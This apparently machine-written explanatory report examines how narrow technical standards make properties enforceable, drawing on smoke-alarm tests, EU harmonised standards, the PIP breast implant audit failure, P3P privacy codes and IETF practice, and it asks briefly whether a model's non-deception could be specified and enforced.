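# How narrow technical standards shape which AI safety properties become enforceable

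## What a technical standard is and when a property can be enforced

A technical standard is an agreed, published specification of how to build, describe, test or manage something. Standards set the dimensions of a plug, the format of a web page and the minimum loudness of a smoke alarm. Committees made up largely of industry engineers write most of them, and nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract requires it. Two of the main international bodies began joint work on standards for artificial intelligence in 2017, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on standards for much of its technical detail.

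Many standards are narrow on purpose. A committee specifies a signal, a file format, a test or a management process. Other people combine it with further parts and choose the purpose, while governments, companies and courts decide what anyone must do with it. This matters for AI safety because a regulator can only act on a failure that it can demonstrate, and what it can demonstrate often depends on what a committee has already specified. A narrow specification can quite easily cover a machine-readable label on a synthetic image, but it is much less clear that one can cover honesty.

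### Four kinds of standard

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something, for people who have already chosen to do it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic protocols, does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards. It asks only that people who claim to follow a standard actually do so. In the current introduction to its work, the IETF likewise says that it does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet". International trade law similarly distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations, although *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, finds the legal definition of a standard too unclear to give regulators certainty.

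In practice, some standards are legally binding and others are voluntary. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes how the United States wrote its standard for child car seats into federal law, while the EU usually doesn't require firms to follow the European standards that support its product rules. A voluntary standard can also become hard to refuse because so many others use it. Nobody is obliged to use the internet's protocols, but a computer that uses different ones cannot communicate with the rest of the network.

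Standards differ a good deal in what an outsider can check. Protocols and formats are rules for messages and files. HTTP, for example, governs how a browser fetches a page. Software can test whether a message follows the rules, and a serious mistake usually shows up at once because the page fails to load. These tests do not cover the content, so a message can follow every rule and still contain false information.

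Vocabulary standards define terms. The international standards bodies have written them for AI, and the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk draws on them. A product cannot pass or fail a vocabulary, but without one, two assessors may measure different things under the same name.

A test with a threshold combines a method of measurement with a number. The method can be very detailed, because two laboratories have to get the same result from the same product. The American child-seat standard is more than 18,000 words long and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, even includes the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). Some documents don't set a threshold. One European project on the trustworthiness of AI aimed to offer only "example metrics", and metrics without a threshold don't determine whether a system passes or fails.

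Management system standards cover an organisation's policies, roles, records and reviews. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known one for AI. An auditor can use such a standard to confirm that a company assesses its risks on schedule and records the results, but can do so without learning whether the company's product is good.

Real standards mix these kinds. According to BSI's *Smoke alarm devices*, the European smoke alarm standard contains requirements, test methods, performance criteria and rules about the manufacturer's instructions.

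### Four standards bodies

Four organisations wrote, or are writing, most of the standards that matter here.

| Body | Field | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Internet protocols | Individuals, who decide by rough consensus |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | The web | Member organisations |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI | National delegations |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | AI | European national standards bodies, working partly at the European Commission's request |

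ISO and IEC are the two general international standards organisations, and SC 42 is their joint subcommittee for AI. Both organisations work through national bodies that governments designate (Kerry 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*). CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The European Commission can ask them for harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support EU law. According to Kerry, the Commission initiated only about 20% of European standards.

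IETF participants make decisions by rough consensus, which means they look for broad agreement on engineering grounds instead of counting votes. They also give weight to experience with working software. Formally, an employee of a large company has no more standing than a student.

### Mechanism and policy

Engineers often separate mechanism, which is what a system can do, from policy, which is the decision about what it should do. On a door, for example, the lock is the mechanism and the list of people who get a key is the policy.

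At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, IETF chair Roman Danyliw called the organisation's protocols building blocks and explained that it does not specify applications or whole platforms, according to the session transcript in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025). Other people build those without needing a central authority's permission. One of Danyliw's examples was work on a digital version of the Red Cross emblem. A specification can settle how a hospital's computers display such an emblem so that other machines recognise it, but it cannot create the duty to spare the hospital, which comes from the law of war.

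Standards bodies have decent reasons for stopping at the mechanism. Alvestrand wrote that the IETF should not take the lead where it lacks the knowledge to make technically sound standards. Nottingham (2023), in *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, pointed out that internet standards cross borders, unlike most laws, and that laws generally apply to the use of a standard, not to the standard itself. Engineers therefore do not need to write any one country's law into a protocol.

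"Building blocks, not policy" is a fair summary of this practice, but it is not an official motto of all four bodies, and taken literally it would be wrong even about the IETF. Alvestrand wrote in the IETF's mission statement that the internet "isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF", and named decentralised control and user empowerment among the ideas the community favours. Choices about mechanism can also carry a lot of policy. Danyliw recalled work on detecting unwanted location trackers, in which the engineers believed they understood the threat until specialists in intimate partner violence reframed the problem from the start.

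Nottingham, who sits on the board that oversees the IETF's architecture, goes further and calls these bodies regulators that regulate through the design of technology. Nottingham's example is the cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The people who maintain the cookie specification have been trying to get rid of third-party cookies, which let outside companies follow someone from site to site. This is a privacy policy in the ordinary sense, and it is feasible because browsers can refuse the cookies. A browser cannot control what a site does with data that its own visitors hand over, and Nottingham would leave that to legislators. On this view, a standard's limits are set by what the engineers' tools can control, which is a more useful guide than any claim of neutrality.

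The European Commission's request for AI standards covered matters such as the "representativeness" of a dataset, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether that is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. If the European standards committee picks a formula for it, the committee has made some policy, even if it didn't mean to.

### Five conditions

A property is enforceable when someone can show with evidence that a product or organisation lacks it, and an authority can then impose a consequence. This requires five conditions. This report uses them to organise the cases from 1985 to 2026, but the list does not come from any statute or standard.

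1. The property has a definition.
2. Someone can obtain evidence of it.
3. A criterion decides pass or fail. A criterion is a statement precise enough that two competent assessors would agree whether a product meets it.
4. Someone with authority requires the property.
5. Failure has a consequence.

A standard can supply the definition, the method for getting evidence and the criterion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), which advises drafters of standards, similarly separates the requirements for a product from the methods for checking them, and both of these from the rules for whoever does the checking. The requirement and the consequence normally come from an outside authority, which may be a legislature, a large customer or a company that controls a product everybody else depends on. The IETF and the W3C, for example, do not formally test or certify that products conform to their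 specifications, as Nottingham notes.

The conditions can fail separately. A parliament can impose a duty too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and a standards committee can publish an exact test that is only voluntary.

### A smoke alarm's loudness

One clause of EN 14604, the European standard for household smoke alarms, is meant to ensure an "adequate" sound output. Assessors can disagree about what is adequate, but the clause defines it by measurement. A battery alarm must produce at least 85 dB(A) (decibels weighted to match human hearing) at three metres after one minute, and at least 82 dB(A) after four minutes. *Smoke alarms in the home* (Engdahl, 2008), a guideline for Europe's fire protection associations, gives the same two minimums. The clause also sets a maximum of 110 dB(A).

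The evidence comes from a test procedure, which Shenzhen ZCT Technology's *Test Report BS EN 14604 Smoke Alarm Devices* (2017) reproduces clause by clause. The laboratory takes at least two alarms and runs their batteries down to about the point where the low-battery warning starts, so that it measures each alarm near its weakest. It mounts each alarm on a board and places a sound meter three metres away, in a place with almost no echo, such as an anechoic chamber or a field on a clear day with little wind. Background noise must be at least 10 dB(A) lower than the alarm. The laboratory then compares the reading with the threshold and records a pass or a fail.

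Under EU law on construction products, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can put the CE mark on a smoke alarm and sell it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to assess products. According to *Markedstilsyn med røykvarslere* (Salte, 2025), a report by the Norwegian Building Authority, manufacturers must use the harmonised standard when they document such products. This is stricter than most EU product law, under which following a harmonised standard is optional and gives the product a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

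The Norwegian authority can stop sales, order a recall and impose fines. In its 2024–2025 campaign, it had a French laboratory test eight types of alarm, twenty units of each, on four criteria, including sound output. Three of the 160 units failed, none of them on loudness. One was dead, one did not respond properly to smoke and one went off as soon as the batteries were inserted. Because all twenty units of a type must pass, each fault failed a whole batch. Retailers withdrew two of the batches. The authority did not pursue the third, reasoning that hardly anyone would install an alarm that never stops ringing. Even with a criterion that leaves no room for argument, an official still used judgement in deciding the consequence.

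*Smoke Alarm, Electric Heater Recalled* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that French authorities seized a smoke alarm in 2011 that was too quiet and also missed common types of fire. A French inquiry in 2013–2014 led to the withdrawal and recall of nearly 75,000 alarms from batches that inspectors judged non-conforming and dangerous. The government answer published by the Assemblée nationale does not break that figure down by fault.

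Loudness meets all five conditions because the standard requires so little. The test measures how loud an alarm is at three metres in an open field. It involves no sleepers and doesn't measure loudness in a bedroom behind a closed door. Engdahl advises householders to place alarms where sleepers will hear them, and mentions that people with impaired hearing pick up a lower tone more easily.

By contrast, "the household is safe from fire" has no agreed definition, since safety depends on the wiring, the candles, the exits and whether the residents can walk. Engdahl reports a suggestion that smoke alarms cut fire deaths in Norway by 20 to 30% a year, but that figure describes a population and cannot show whether a particular house is safe. A full set of conforming alarms would not show this either, because in some smouldering fires the smoke cools before it reaches the ceiling, and both main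 types of alarm have failed to sound. Without a criterion for safety, an authority has nothing definite to require or penalise.

Governments break the property up into parts that an inspector can check. French rules prescribe where the smoke alarm goes and how to maintain it, and take the device's minimum characteristics from EN 14604, according to another government answer from the Assemblée nationale. It is useful to know that a house meets these rules, but a house that passes every check can still burn down with people inside.

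### A model that does not deceive

The same five questions apply to the sentence "the model does not deceive its users", which many people would like to be able to enforce. Here "the model" means a system such as the large language model behind a chatbot.

A definition would have to specify whether it covers honest mistakes, misleading omissions, flattery, or lies told in a story that the user asked for. If it requires that the model in some sense had the truth available and stated something else, the assessor needs a way to find that out. The assessor also has to decide whether a few thousand test conversations can represent all the others. This is much less obvious than it is for smoke alarms, where two can represent thousands because a factory makes them nearly identical and their circuits do one thing. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised the same difficulty about "robustness", asking how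 much testing is enough and of which situations, and warned that some AI systems are opaque even to their developers and can behave unexpectedly after testing.

A criterion might be a maximum rate of deceptive answers on a fixed set of questions, if two competent graders reading the same transcript would agree on which answers were deceptive. Someone would then have to require the developer, or the company that offers the model to customers, to meet that criterion, and decide what happens after a failure. The sentence may be like "the household is safe from fire", in that only some parts of it can ever meet all five conditions. It is still an open question which parts those would be.

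## European product law hands technical detail to standards, 1985 to 2024

The smoke alarm standard is part of a system of product law that European governments agreed on in 1985. Before then, the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical requirements directly into its laws, usually for one kind of product at a time. In March 1985 a British minister told Parliament that this work had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

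The governments mostly wanted the same things, and their ministers had accepted in 1984 that national safety rules had equally valid aims but differed in technique. A law that fixed every technique therefore made them negotiate over the part on which they differed. The European Commission's *Major developments from 1 January 1985 to the Milan European Council* lists a proposal of 30 January 1985 for a change of method, "in the interests of efficiency and speed".

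In May 1985, ministers in the Council of the European Communities approved the *New approach to technical harmonization and standards*. Under the New Approach, laws state only "essential requirements", such as safety, and standards bodies write the technical specifications. These specifications are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that products following them meet the essential requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). One law can therefore cover a wide range of products, which the ministers hoped would stop the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

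They also wanted essential requirements precise enough to enforce, so that an assessor could certify a product against the law even if no standard existed. That precision is hard to achieve in a law that is supposed to leave out the technical detail.

### From request to presumption

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out most of the current route to a harmonised standard.

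1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard, after consulting stakeholder groups. The request sets a deadline and says what the standard must cover. The organisation has one month to say whether it accepts.
2. A technical committee writes the draft. Meanwhile, national standards bodies may not publish new standards of their own that conflict with the planned one.
3. The draft goes out for public comment, under the standards organisations' own procedures. An organisation must reply within three months to comments from the Commission or a national standards body.
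4. The national standards bodies decide whether to adopt the text. Consumer, environmental and trade union groups can join the discussion and comment on drafts, but since a 2022 amendment the regulation has reserved this decision for representatives of the national bodies.
5. The Commission and the standards organisation assess whether the text complies with the request.
6. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Journal prints a reference to the standard, not its text.
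7. Products that meet the listed standard then benefit from the presumption of conformity, under whichever law the standard supports.

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard before or after it is listed. The Commission then decides whether to list the standard, or to restrict or withdraw its listing. The AI Act uses the same route. Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that conform to listed standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

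### Why firms follow voluntary standards

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that most manufacturers follow the standard, although they can show in other ways that a product is legal. They follow it mainly because it shifts the burden of proof. The European Commission explains that a product that meets the standard is presumed to conform, so public authorities have to prove that it doesn't. A firm that departs from the standard has to prove that its product complies.

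Under the 1985 resolution, a manufacturer that followed a standard could often declare for itself that its product conformed, whereas one that preferred its own design needed an attestation from an independent body. A toy maker, for example, might invent a new way to attach small parts. The new method may well be safer than the standard one, but the company has to pay someone to assess it, and the assessor has no published threshold to apply.

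A listed standard also restricts governments. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany for imposing extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. The 1985 resolution did let a state take a dangerous product off the market, even one with a certificate, but the state had to tell the Commission why, including whether the maker had misapplied the standard or the standard itself was deficient.

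### Auditing a factory that cheats

For riskier products, EU law requires assessment by a notified body, which may spend more time on the maker's procedures than on the product. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, shows how badly this can fail. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants, at random, with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. They kept the industrial purchases out of the company's books and falsified invoices so that PIP seemed to have bought the expected amount of medical gel.

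DW reported that the scandal broke in 2010, after doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received them. Many could only find out which gel their implants contained by having them removed.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Under the applicable procedure, the notified body examined the product's design file and PIP's quality system, then made periodic visits to confirm that PIP was following the system. The notified body had to presume that a quality system was adequate if it followed the relevant harmonised standards. The EU Court of Justice's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced beforehand. TÜV never looked at PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants. According to Medical Xpress' *Court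 clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

The law required an approved gel, and a laboratory could have tested whether an implant contained it, but nobody had to run that test routinely. TÜV audited PIP's procedures instead, on dates that PIP knew in advance. A quality system audit can catch carelessness at an honest company, because the records will show it, but PIP wrote its records to deceive. The same weakness could affect AI, where the Commission has also requested a standard on quality management systems.

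### What the auditor had to check

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected the claim. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, then asked the EU Court of Justice what EU law had required of TÜV.

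The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (February 2017) held that a notified body could make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had no general duty to do so. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions for compensating those people to national law.

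This duty is somewhat circular, because an auditor who must investigate only after seeing evidence can avoid the duty by not seeing any. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that announced visits would ever uncover a fraud like PIP's, and ask how TÜV could have learned of it except from public sources. They add that certification isn't designed to detect fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules. Schmitt finally lost in June 2017, when the German court found no basis for saying that TÜV knew or should have known of the fraud.

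EU legislators had already changed the rules that April. The new Medical Devices Regulation requires unannounced inspections at least every five years. Inspectors must take samples of the product and check that the amount of raw material matches the number of devices made. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that these are the duties Schmitt said TÜV already had. The regulation does not say whether a notified body must compensate patients.

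### The French courts disagree

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013, a court in Toulon held it liable in a case brought by 1,599 women and six distributors. The court thought TÜV should have reacted when the US authorities took action against PIP's products in 2000. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence considered the American findings irrelevant and reversed the decision in 2015, so hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages.

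In October 2018 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that judgment and sent the case to Paris. Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) describes the ruling as requiring TÜV to check the implants and the documents on raw materials. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) gives a narrower account, in which a notified body had to take specific measures once evidence pointed to a problem. The narrower account fits the EU Court's ruling better.

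Three French appeal courts then reached different results within months. The Versailles court ruled in TÜV's favour in January 2021. In February, the Aix-en-Provence court held TÜV liable in another case, a ruling it described as a first for a French appeal court (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). It awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May, the Paris court also found TÜV negligent but rejected many of the claims, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

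The judges in Aix said TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel that PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. This is hard to reconcile with Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account, in which PIP forged invoices to hide that gap. An auditor who read only PIP's own papers might have missed it, though one who asked the supplier for its sales figures probably would not have. The new raw-material check could also miss such a gap if the auditor relies on the manufacturer's figures.

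In May 2023 the Cour de cassation quashed all or part of the three appeal judgments. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* calls this "another step in the dispute". Ten years after the first Toulon judgment, French courts were still deciding what the auditor owed the women with the implants.

### Is a harmonised standard part of the law?

A building dispute in Dublin raised the question of a harmonised standard's legal status. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite, a mineral that contains sulphur. Rock taken from the building failed tests against the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur content.

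Irish Asphalt, the supplier, argued that the standard laid down how and when to test the rock and, if it was EU law, should override the Irish rule that goods must be fit for their purpose. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the EU Court of Justice agreed that a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", because the standard determines whether a product benefits from the presumption. But the Court said that the legislation governed access to the market, so an Irish court hearing a contract claim was not bound by the standard's test method or timing. The builder could use tests on rock dug out of the finished building.

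Lawyers still disagree about how much the phrase means. According to *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017), the judgment caused "a serious crisis of faith" in the idea that standards are simply voluntary, and the European Parliament called for more control over them. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the phrase concerns only the Court's power to interpret standards when national courts ask it to. The judgment gives this narrow reading some support, since the phrase appears in an answer about jurisdiction. However, the Court based that answer on the legal effect of the presumption, which exists whether or not anyone goes to court.

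Charging people to read standards is awkward if those standards are part of the law, but standards bodies own the copyright and earn much of their income from selling copies. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because of the copyright and saw no overriding public interest in release (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

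The Court of Justice sided with the groups in March 2024. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* summarizes the ruling as holding that such standards should be available free of charge because they form part of EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) accepts an overriding public interest in disclosure but insists that the copyright itself is not in question. These positions are compatible, since a right to read a document need not include a right to republish it. The ruling matters for enforcement because people outside industry can more easily check a product against a criterion they can read.

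### Who is making the rules?

Some critics conclude that private organisations are making law. Medzmariashvili's *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards* questioned whether the EU may legally delegate rule-making to them. ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, complained in *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) that standards had gained clear legal effects while the system for producing them had hardly changed. A legislature may require a product to be safe, but a committee chooses the test and often the numerical threshold, and every national authority has to respect that choice once the standard is listed.

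Defenders reply that the Commission requests each standard, assesses it and can refuse to list it, and that firms may comply by other means. Both points are true, and the Court considered them in *James Elliott*. It treated the Commission's control as a reason to regard the standard as part of EU law, and held that the standard had legal effects even though firms could prove compliance in other ways.

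The Commission, a public authority, decides whether a standard gets legal force, but it has less control over the content because it does not write the text. Manufacturers are free to comply by other means, which is probably most useful to those who can afford a separate assessment. This freedom does not help a patient or a householder who thinks the standard is too weak.

Closer public control also has drawbacks. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen welcome the Court's rulings for giving individuals more legal protection, but concede that private standards could take on the characteristics of the legislation they were meant to replace. They cite the legal scholar Schepel, who feared that such judicial scrutiny would "paralyse" European standardisation before making it more trustworthy.

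## Internet and web standards leave policy to others, 1995 to 2010

Under European product law, legislators state a goal and ask a standards body for the technical detail. The internet's standards bodies had no legislature above them, so when they left a policy question out of a specification, nobody in particular was responsible for answering it. This happened with formats for rating web pages and for privacy policies, and when the IETF refused to design wiretaps.

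### An idea from operating systems

Operating-system research did much to establish the habit of separating mechanism from policy. In the early 1970s, Carnegie Mellon University built C.mmp, a computer that joined up to 16 minicomputers, and Hydra, the core ("kernel") of its operating system. An operating system makes decisions such as which program runs next and how much memory it gets. In traditional systems, privileged code made these decisions, and *The Hydra System* explains that any error in that code could bring down the whole machine. Hydra's designers wanted to let users experiment, so they tried to move such decisions into ordinary programs.

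Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, credited the computer scientist Brinch Hansen with the case for this separation. They wrote that it leaves complex decisions "in the hands of the person who should make them", meaning the designer of the higher-level system. In their view, "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". The kernel can check whether a program has permission to open a file, but the system's security depends partly on who grants permissions.

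Completely separating policy from mechanism turned out to be impractical. Wulf (1981) explained in *HYDRA Cmmp An Experimental Computer System* that a user's policy program might contain bugs or try to monopolise the machine, and that consulting it before every decision would take too long. The kernel therefore kept a simple scheduler that ran programs in order of priority and let programs of equal priority take turns. Outside programs set the priorities and the length of a turn. Wulf called this a "parametrized policy". The designers decided how programs would share a processor and let other people choose the numbers. Levin and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA* that the policy left in the kernel only settled conflicting requests for hardware, and only as far as fairness required, although deciding what counts as fair is also a policy choice.

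Hydra's kernel enforced whatever permissions people chose, but the internet has no kernel to do this. A protocol can carry someone's wishes to another machine, whose owner may ignore them. For example, a website can use a robots.txt file to ask web crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but the crawlers can ignore the request.

### Designing for tussle

*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) reworked the old principle for a network whose users no longer agreed. The internet's creators had shared a goal, but by 2002 rights holders wanted to stop music fans from exchanging recordings, and governments wanted to listen to conversations that people wanted to keep private. Clark and colleagues called the process in which parties pursue conflicting interests "the tussle". Societies manage such conflicts through laws, judges and public opinion without ever reaching a final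 outcome, and the paper advised engineers to expect the same of the network.

Above all, they wanted engineers to "design for variation in outcome", so that results could differ from place to place and the parties could fight within the design instead of breaking it. This led to two more specific principles:

- **Keep the things people fight over apart from everything else.** Internet domain names fail this test, because the same name identifies a machine and expresses a trademark. Trademark disputes therefore spill over into the naming of machines.
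- **Let every party express a choice.** Email does this fairly well, since users can pick a mail server that is reliable or has a good spam filter.

"Tussle in Cyberspace" told engineers, "You are designing a playing field, not the outcome", but it also argued that the field could not be neutral. A mechanism limits which policies anyone can choose, so the paper described the rule of separating mechanism from policy as perhaps too simple. It kept separation as an aim because even a partial separation can stop one dispute from spreading to the rest of the system.

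Alvestrand made a similar argument two years later in the IETF's mission statement, attributing the community's preferences more to what engineers chose to create than to what technology made possible. The statement also limits the IETF's responsibility to the protocols it owns. The IETF answers for every aspect of those protocols and does not try to control others.

The tussle paper is less helpful on enforcement. Clark and colleagues suggested that firewalls, which block some network traffic, should have to reveal the limits they impose, but conceded that there was no obvious way to enforce this, which made it "a courtesy, not a real requirement". They were content to leave some problems to regulation and public opinion, which is reasonable as long as a regulator acts.

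### PICS: a format for labels

The W3C published the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) in 1996, when American politicians were trying to keep indecent material away from children online. PICS was a format for labels that parents could use to filter pages, as an alternative to a legal ban, and it contained no ratings of its own.

An organisation that wanted to rate pages first published a machine-readable description of its categories and scales. A label then gave a page's score on each scale. The page's owner could put the label in the page, or a third party could supply one from its own server without needing the owner's consent. Filtering software compared the label with the parent's settings and showed or blocked the page. One rating system, RSACi, scored language, nudity, sex and violence from 0 to 4. Internet Explorer could read these scores, so a parent could allow violence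 at level 1 and block anything higher. A church or a teachers' union could have published different scales in the same format.

This is close to what Clark and colleagues later recommended, because each household could get a different result from the same technology. But an employer, an internet provider or a government could use the same labels to filter the pages other people saw, possibly without telling them. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this objection in the late 1990s.

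PICS also did not require anyone to label pages, or to label them honestly, and most sites never added labels. Parents therefore had to choose between blocking unlabelled pages, which made up most of the web, and allowing them, which removed most of the protection.

### P3P: a format for privacy policies

The W3C took a similar approach to privacy with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which it published in 2002 as part of an industry effort at self-regulation. P3P let a website state its privacy policy in a form that software could read. (Do Not Track, a later signal, went in the opposite direction, from the browser to the site.)

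A full P3P policy is a structured file that describes what data a site collects, why, who receives it and how long the site keeps it. A compact policy summarises the part about cookies in a string of short codes, which the site sends with the cookie. For example, TEL means the site uses data for telemarketing, and IND means it may keep data indefinitely. A browser can compare the codes with the user's preferences and accept or reject the cookie accordingly.

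P3P did not require any particular level of privacy. A site could keep all the data it collected indefinitely, share it with unrelated third parties, and still publish a valid policy, as long as the policy disclosed this. The specification did require sites to make compact statements "in good faith" and to back them with a full policy.

By default, versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected a third-party cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the policy showed that the site used the cookie to collect personal information without offering a choice. Many site administrators adopted compact policies because of this blocking.

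### What the Carnegie Mellon study found

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked how well sites used P3P's codes. Lorrie Cranor had sat on the steering group for the P3P specification, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010).

The researchers combined four lists: addresses that a P3P search engine had stored, sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, the 100 most-visited websites and 75 advertising networks. This gave them 55,636 addresses. In August 2010 their software visited each one and collected compact policies from 33,139. They then used scripts to find codes that P3P does not define, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradict each other. For instance, a site contradicts itself if it claims to hold no identifiable data but also declares that it collects email addresses.

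The scripts found errors in 11,176 compact policies, or about 34%. A few companies that hosted many sites inflated this figure, and grouping sites by domain lowers it to 24%. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that P3P requires. Among the 100 most-visited websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. The sample came mostly from one search engine's records, so these percentages may not hold for all sites that used P3P.

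Some errors look like typing mistakes, such as OPT for OTP. Others are harder to explain as accidents. Amazon's compact policy contained only AMZN, which is not a valid code. Facebook's contained only HONK in 2009. By 2010 it had two valid codes, but they covered how disputes are resolved, not how Facebook used data.

Internet Explorer would have let through about 98% of the faulty policies, because it searched only for combinations of codes that it counted as unsatisfactory. A site that sent a made-up word therefore kept its third-party cookies, while one that sent no policy or honestly described intrusive tracking could lose them. On its support pages, Microsoft recommended an invalid string of three codes to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking. That string appeared 2,756 times and accounted for about a quarter of the faulty policies.

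Another popular string is more worrying because its form was correct. A blogger had recommended it in 2002 as a way to get a cookie past any privacy setting. The researchers found it 4,360 times, and their scripts found no errors in any copy. They then manually examined 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no ordinary privacy policy on half of those sites, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the string's codes.

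The scripts could detect malformed statements but not false ones. To show that a well-formed statement is false, an investigator needs to know what the site does with the data on its own servers, which outsiders can't see. The site's written privacy policy is some evidence, but it may also be vague or wrong. The 34% is therefore a minimum for errors of all kinds and doesn't measure how many sites were lying.

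### Why nobody punished false statements

The law was not the main obstacle. According to Leon and colleagues, regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. In *P3P deployment on websites* (2008), Cranor, Egelman and colleagues considered such a policy to be as legally valid as one written in ordinary language. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices and had already done so over written privacy policies.

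People foresaw the problem before P3P was final. In January 2002, Ben Wright proposed that sites send codes that would satisfy Internet Explorer, plus an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied that this plainly violated the specification, under which unknown codes do not change a policy's meaning, and that many people expected the FTC to consider the trick deceptive.

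By the time of the 2010 study, the FTC had not brought a case over a machine-readable policy, although Leon and colleagues thought it had the authority. They did not report its reasons. A company could argue that it had misled a browser and not a person, since hardly any visitors read the codes. Lawyers were also unsure whether anyone could enforce an agreement based on a browser's simplified reading of a policy. Under P3P's rules, a site that omits the codes for types of data effectively denies collecting any, but a company that used AMZN might answer that a meaningless word makes no statement.

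Other organisations could have penalised sites for errors in their policies. TRUSTe could have withheld its seal, but 134 of the 391 TRUSTe sites with compact policies had errors, and the researchers inferred that TRUSTe wasn't checking the policies. Microsoft could have made its browser reject malformed policies. Leon and colleagues expected this to reduce errors, though some sites might have switched to errors that are harder for software to detect. The W3C ran an online tool that checked a policy's form, but there was no penalty for failing the check.

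A 2002 law required US federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* cites the law and the government's guidance. Commercial websites had no such duty. Justia's *In Re FACEBOOK INTERNET TRACKING LITIGATION* (2015) shows that plaintiffs suing Facebook later filed the Carnegie Mellon study of the false codes as an exhibit.

In a 2025 session that Digital Watch transcribed, the IETF's chair said the IETF judges its work by voluntary adoption. Tens of thousands of sites voluntarily adopted P3P's compact policies, but adoption is a poor measure of success for a standard meant to carry true statements, because a site can adopt the standard and still make false ones.

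### The IETF refuses to design wiretaps

In 1999 an IETF working group was designing a way for the parts of a telephone switch to communicate over a network. Many countries require telephone companies to help the police tap calls, and some participants asked whether the new standard should include a wiretapping feature. The IETF had never added one, so its managers opened the question to everyone. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list called Raven, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. *WIRED*, quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, described "a grim debate" that lasted four months. Few people spoke strongly in favour of the feature and many spoke against it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

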